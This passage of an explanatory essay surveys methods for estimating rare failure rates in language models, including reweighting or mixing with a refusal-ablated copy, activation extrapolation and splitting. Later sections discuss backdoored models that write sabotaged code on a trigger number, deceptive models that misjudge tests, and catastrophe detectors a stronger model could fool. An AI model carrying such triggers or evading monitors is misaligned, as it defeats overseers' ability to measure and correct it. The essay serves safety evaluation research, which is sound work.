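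Importance sampling gives the correct probability on average, provided the altered copy can write every answer the original can. But that average may depend on a very rare sample. Suppose the question has a second harmful answer, which the original model gives once in 5,000 tries and the copy only once in a million. The true elicitation probability is then 3 in 10,000. In 500 samples the copy will almost certainly never write the second answer, so the estimate will be 1 in 10,000. If the second answer does appear, its weight of 200 raises the estimate to about 0.4. A developer who runs the method once will nearly always get an estimate that is too low and looks precise.

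So the copy has to fail in the same ways as the original. Steering it towards compliance with harmful requests suits a study of those requests. But to study the syrup question, the developer would need a copy that often confuses pounds and kilograms, and would have to suspect that confusion before making the copy.

### Mixing a model with a less safe one

A similar idea uses the whole range of models between the original and the less safe copy. Pernice and Aranguri call it Logit Path Extrapolation and describe it in a post, *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*. A logit is the raw score a model gives each possible next word before turning the scores into probabilities. At every word, they mix the scores of two models:

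mixed score = α × original + (1 − α) × less safe

The original model, at α = 1, was Qwen 3 4B, a small open model. The less safe model, at α = 0, was a version of it with the internal direction that produces refusals removed. As α increased, the logarithm of a harmful request's success rate fell roughly along a straight line wherever the rate was below 50%. The researchers therefore measure the rate at values of α where the request often succeeds, fit a line, and use it to estimate the rate at α = 1.

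Suppose a request succeeds in 40% of attempts at α = 0.4, 10% at 0.5 and 2.5% at 0.6. The rate falls fourfold with each step of 0.1. If that trend continues, the rate at α = 1, the original model, would be 2.5%/256, or about 1 in 10,000. This estimate takes 300 attempts, 100 at each value of α, while the developer would need about 30,000 attempts on the original model to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

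Chance also affects this estimate a lot. If five of the 100 attempts at α = 0.6 succeed, the fitted line gives about 1 in 1,400 at α = 1. If only one succeeds, it gives about 1 in 137,000. The real method uses smaller steps, so it fits the line to more points, but the error from a slightly wrong slope still grows as the line is extended to α = 1.

The factor of 30 in the post's title refers to ranking requests, which is easier than estimating their success rates. Pernice and Aranguri took 200 harmful requests, kept those that never succeeded in 100 attempts, and checked which of them succeeded at least once in 100,000. Their method needed up to 30 times fewer attempts than direct sampling to do equally well at ranking the requests that succeeded above those that didn't. This would help a red team decide which requests to pursue, but it doesn't show how accurate the estimated rates are.

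The method also beat importance sampling, but the comparison is not quite fair because Pernice and Aranguri sampled directly from the less safe model. Angell and colleagues had found that blending and switching between the two models made the estimates much steadier.

Nobody knows why the line is straight, and Pernice and Aranguri warn that it may not be straight in other settings. They suggest applying the method to whole test procedures, for example to estimate the chance that an automated red team finds any harmful answer in a long conversation. If that worked, a red team that found nothing could still estimate how close it came to finding something.

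### Estimating without a failing input

The other three methods need examples of the failure, or at least inputs on which it is possible. The Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded, wants to estimate the probability without either. Its post *Estimating tail risk in neural networks* argues that there are too many possible inputs for any search to be thorough enough. But a red team produces inputs with certain probabilities, so the chance that it would produce a catastrophic one is a definite number, even if it never does. The Center wants to calculate that number from the structure of the network.

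The post gives the example of a detector that flags an action as catastrophic only if 20 internal quantities are large at the same time. If each is large on one input in 100 and they are independent, the chance that all 20 are large together is (1/100)^20, or 1 in 10^40. Such a failure is too rare for anyone to observe, but estimating its probability takes only a few thousand ordinary inputs.

A simple version of the programme models a network one layer at a time. It describes the activations at the first layer with a bell curve, calculates the bell curve that best matches the activations at the next layer, and continues to the output. If the final quantity has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the model fails when that quantity exceeds 5, the bell curve gives a failure probability of about 1 in 3.5 million.

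Suppose that one input in 1,000 is of an unusual kind, for which the standard deviation is 3. The standard deviation over all inputs barely changes, but the model now fails on about 1 input in 21,000. The bell curve's estimate is more than 100 times too low because the failures come from a small group of inputs that hardly affects the average.

The Center admits that this layer-by-layer approach has fundamental flaws and did no better than importance sampling in its early experiments. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton ran such a comparison on transformers with one, two and four layers. Current language models are also transformers, but with many more layers. The task was to estimate how often a particular word would be the model's most likely next word after a string of randomly drawn words.

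One of their methods samples inputs that make the target word more likely and reweights them, as Angell and colleagues do with answers. Another extrapolates from activations by splitting each one into a part that favours the target word and a remainder, then combining every first part with every remainder as if the two were independent. A thousand real inputs produce a million combinations. Suppose the model outputs the target word only when a large first part occurs with a suitable remainder, and each occurs on 1 in 1,000 inputs. The method estimates a probability of 1 in a million, but the true rate is 1 in 1,000 if the two always occur on the same inputs and zero if they never do.

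Importance sampling performed best in Wu and Hilton's comparison. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) re-examined that comparison and found that the best method depends on how errors are scored. The paper used Wu and Hilton's models, eight kinds of random input, and 256 target words with true rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. The true rates came from running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs.

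For the rarest words, importance sampling often found no input that produced the target, so it returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton's scoring rule can't handle zeros, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates. A developer wouldn't have the true rates in practice, so Parulekar and Liu designed a rule that accepts zeros and can penalize underestimates more than overestimates, or both equally.

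The choice of scoring rule matters because the methods err in different directions. Under the rule Wu and Hilton used, the penalty for an estimate p when the true rate is q is q/p − ln(q/p) − 1. The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. Recombining activations tends to overestimate, so it does well under this rule. Parulekar and Liu's method has less bias and does better when the rule penalizes errors in both directions about equally, except on the two-layer model, where the two methods nearly tied.

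Their method, called splitting, breaks one very rare event into several fairly common ones:

1. Start with a set of activations, say 1,000, that look like those from ordinary inputs.
2. Keep the tenth that come closest to producing the target word.
3. Copy these until there are 1,000 again, and shift each copy slightly at random without letting it fall further from the target.
4. Repeat until the activations produce the word.

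If this takes nine rounds, the estimate is (1/10)^9, or 1 in a billion. It is calculated from a few thousand activations and the small shifts between rounds. In the experiment, the method rarely gave an estimate of zero, but its errors varied more from word to word than those of recombination. Some of its estimates were far too low, mostly because the curve fitted to the activations had the wrong shape far from its centre.

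Parulekar and Liu caution that at a rate of 1 in a billion, their "true" rate is based on about four occurrences and could easily be off by half. Splitting can also reach activations that no actual text would produce. They call the estimates diagnostic evidence to combine with other tests, and they do not claim to have shown anything about the safety of deployed models.

The Center's latest result is for simpler networks, made of plain layers with many units each and random, untrained connections. It appears in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), by Hilton, Christiano and others. The method carries a description of the activations from layer to layer without running any inputs through the network. The description uses numbers called cumulants, which extend the average and the variance to finer details of a distribution's shape. According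 to Parulekar and Liu, the method can outperform direct sampling, including on rare events.

This is progress, because the programme had struggled to beat simple baselines. But a random network is a favourable case, because treating its connections as unrelated is close to the truth. Training creates relationships between a network's parts, and a hidden trigger would consist of such relationships. The researchers hope to use the idea to train against rare failures, which would require it to work on trained networks.

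### How far each method has got

| | Inputs assumed | Lowest rate tested | Models | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating from the worst inputs (Anthropic) | Test inputs drawn from the same source as later ones | The worst of up to 90,000 inputs | Commercial Claude models | Kinds of input that are missing from the test |
| Reweighting a less safe copy (Angell and colleagues) | A fixed list of requests | About 1 in 10,000 | Open models, mostly 1 to 8 billion parameters | Bad answers that the copy seldom gives |
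| Mixing with a less safe model (Pernice and Aranguri) | A fixed list of requests | About 1 in 100,000 | One open model, 4 billion parameters | Failures that depart from the straight line |
| Extrapolating from activations (Parulekar and Liu) | Randomly drawn words | 1 in a billion | Transformers of one to four layers | Activations unlike any in the sample, and failures longer than one word |

The very low rates come from tiny models and random inputs. The experiments on commercial models used test inputs written by another model, and the reweighting and mixing experiments didn't draw their inputs from a deployment distribution. None of the experiments estimated a failure rate of 1 in 10 million on realistic messages to a full-sized model, so they don't yet answer the question about the syrup fault.

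A developer could combine the methods. Angell and colleagues wrote 309 harmful requests in 25 wordings each and used importance sampling to estimate the elicitation probability of all 7,725 prompts. They then used 30% of the prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among the rest, and the forecasts matched the estimates well. If a developer replayed 100,000 old conversations and estimated q for each, extending the tail would give some information about the next 10 million, provided that they came from the same kinds of users.

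### Do rare failures resemble common ones?

These methods all estimate the probability of rare failures from something more frequent. They extrapolate from the worst test inputs to worse ones, from a less safe copy of the model to the original, or from ordinary activations to unusual ones. All of them depend on rare failures being a more extreme version of what the developer can already see.

There is good reason to believe this for refusals. Models are trained not to help with weapons, and the training works better on some requests than on others. Researchers have found that removing a single direction from a model's activations can switch off most of its refusals, so gradually weakening that direction should make harmful answers gradually more common. Most of the successful experiments were about refusals.

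Hidden triggers break the assumption. Suppose a model writes sabotaged code whenever a message contains one particular eight-digit project number, and otherwise behaves perfectly. If only one customer works on that project, and one in every 10 million messages sent to the model comes from that customer and contains the number, the probability of failure in deployment is 1 in 10 million per message.

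A test on 100,000 messages will almost certainly not include the trigger number. The ten highest elicitation probabilities then come from ordinary weaknesses, and the forecast is the same as for a model without the trigger. Steering the model or mixing it with a less safe one gives accurate estimates for the messages in the test, but none of them contains the number.

Extrapolating from activations does no better if the signal that recognises the number is exactly zero on every test message, because a curve fitted to a thousand zeros gives any other value a probability of zero. If the signal is noisy and gets a little stronger when a message contains seven of the eight digits, the fitted curve might give some indication of the failure. Even then, the method would have to distinguish that signal from thousands of others.

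Only somebody who worked out how the network checks the number could calculate the risk without seeing a failure. If the check compares eight digits and each matches a random digit one time in ten, a random number has a 1 in 100 million chance of passing. But customers don't choose project numbers at random, and the real rate is ten times higher. The error would be far larger for a trigger like the factors of RSA-2048, because the chance that they appear in an input depends on whether somebody publishes them.

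In a more realistic case, a deceptive model sometimes misjudges whether it is being tested. The Center's *Estimating tail risk in neural networks* argues that such a model has a small but real chance of misbehaving during training, whereas a harmless model has practically none, because a complicated catastrophe is very unlikely to happen by accident. If the deceptive model misbehaves once in a billion messages and the harmless one once in 10^40, an estimate that is off by a factor of a million still distinguishes them.

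This makes the task much easier than estimating a precise rate, but only for models that sometimes mistake a test for real use. A model that waits for an exact code would not make that mistake. The syrup fault is not deceptive either, and a unit error is the kind of mistake a harmless model does make by accident.

Whether ordinary faults behave like refusals or like triggers is an open question. The model might also make occasional errors on other mixtures of units, such as a wrong dose for ibuprofen or for a child weighed in stones. A developer who tested many dosage questions would then see raised elicitation probabilities, and the forecast would include the syrup fault. If the model handles every other mixture perfectly, the developer would have no raised probabilities from which to extrapolate.

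### The estimate is only as good as the detector

These methods all estimate the probability that a judge will flag the output, so they estimate the probability of harm only indirectly. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, even a perfect estimator can't return less than 1 in 10,000, however safe the model is. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's mistakes carry over into their estimates, and that a capable enough model could produce harm that the judge doesn't notice.

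For catastrophes the judge's task is harder. The Center calls it a catastrophe detector and imagines a weaker, trusted model that examines the stronger model's proposed actions. The weaker model could take more time, question the stronger one about its plan, run its own experiments and flag anything it doesn't understand. The post lists two ways in which it could still fail:

- The stronger model may know of a catastrophic action that the detector has no chance of recognising. It could then act on it, and the estimate would remain at zero.
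- Some harmless actions may fool the detector. If these are more common than a deceptive model's slips, they hide the difference between a deceptive model and a harmless one.

In the forum discussion of the post, a reader objected that if developers train a model to lower its estimated risk, the model can learn to fool the detector, just as it could learn to fool a monitor that checked every output. The respondent agreed that the detector has to be reasonably robust, but suggested that a one-in-a-million chance of catching any particular catastrophe would be enough.

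The reply makes sense for telling models apart. Suppose a deceptive model attempts something catastrophic on one message in 1,000, and the detector recognises one such attempt in a million. The flagged rate is then 1 in a billion. If the detector almost never flags a harmless model, a good estimator can still distinguish the two. But if the detector wrongly flags one harmless message in 100 million, the deceptive model's flagged rate is only a tenth higher than the harmless model's, and a method with errors of a factor of ten can't reliably detect that difference.

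The reply doesn't help someone who wants to know the actual risk. In this example the estimate is 1 in a billion and the true rate is 1 in 1,000, so a hospital that relied on the estimate would underestimate the risk by a factor of a million.

The Center has put little work into detectors because it thinks estimating the rate is more likely to fail. That may be right for the Center's research, but for a company releasing a model today, the detector is probably the bigger obstacle, since the available judges disagree on the responses that matter most.

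### Checking an estimate

Researchers can confirm an estimate only by counting failures, so every method has passed its tests at failure rates high enough to count. Estimates of lower rates assume that the same straight-line trend continues. Another reader of the Center's post pointed out that formal guarantees about neural networks tend to be very loose. The reply was that the Center wants a best guess, not a guarantee. A best guess avoids the looseness, but it is hard to know whether it is reasonable, particularly once developers train against it.

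Evaluators can check an estimation method by planting faults at a known frequency in the test traffic and seeing whether people who don't know about them estimate the right rate. Like red-teaming, this check covers only the kinds of fault that people think of.

The other check is to compare the estimate with failures found in deployment, as OpenAI did with its Deployment Simulation forecasts. If the judge raised one false alarm per 10,000 messages, it would flag about 250,000 harmless ChatGPT messages a day along with the syrup fault's 250 or so failures. People who read 10,000 randomly chosen flagged messages should find about ten real failures if the estimate is right, and about 100 if the true rate is ten times higher. One day's traffic and a few weeks of reading would be enough to catch a large error, at least for failures the judge can recognise.

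Jones and colleagues suggest continuing the forecast after release. A developer would track the highest elicitation probability seen so far and recalculate how much longer the service can run before a failure becomes likely. The forecast is updated with whatever users send, so new traffic doesn't have to resemble the old. The forecast would give no warning of the project number, because the highest elicitation probability would stay low until the first message that contained the number.
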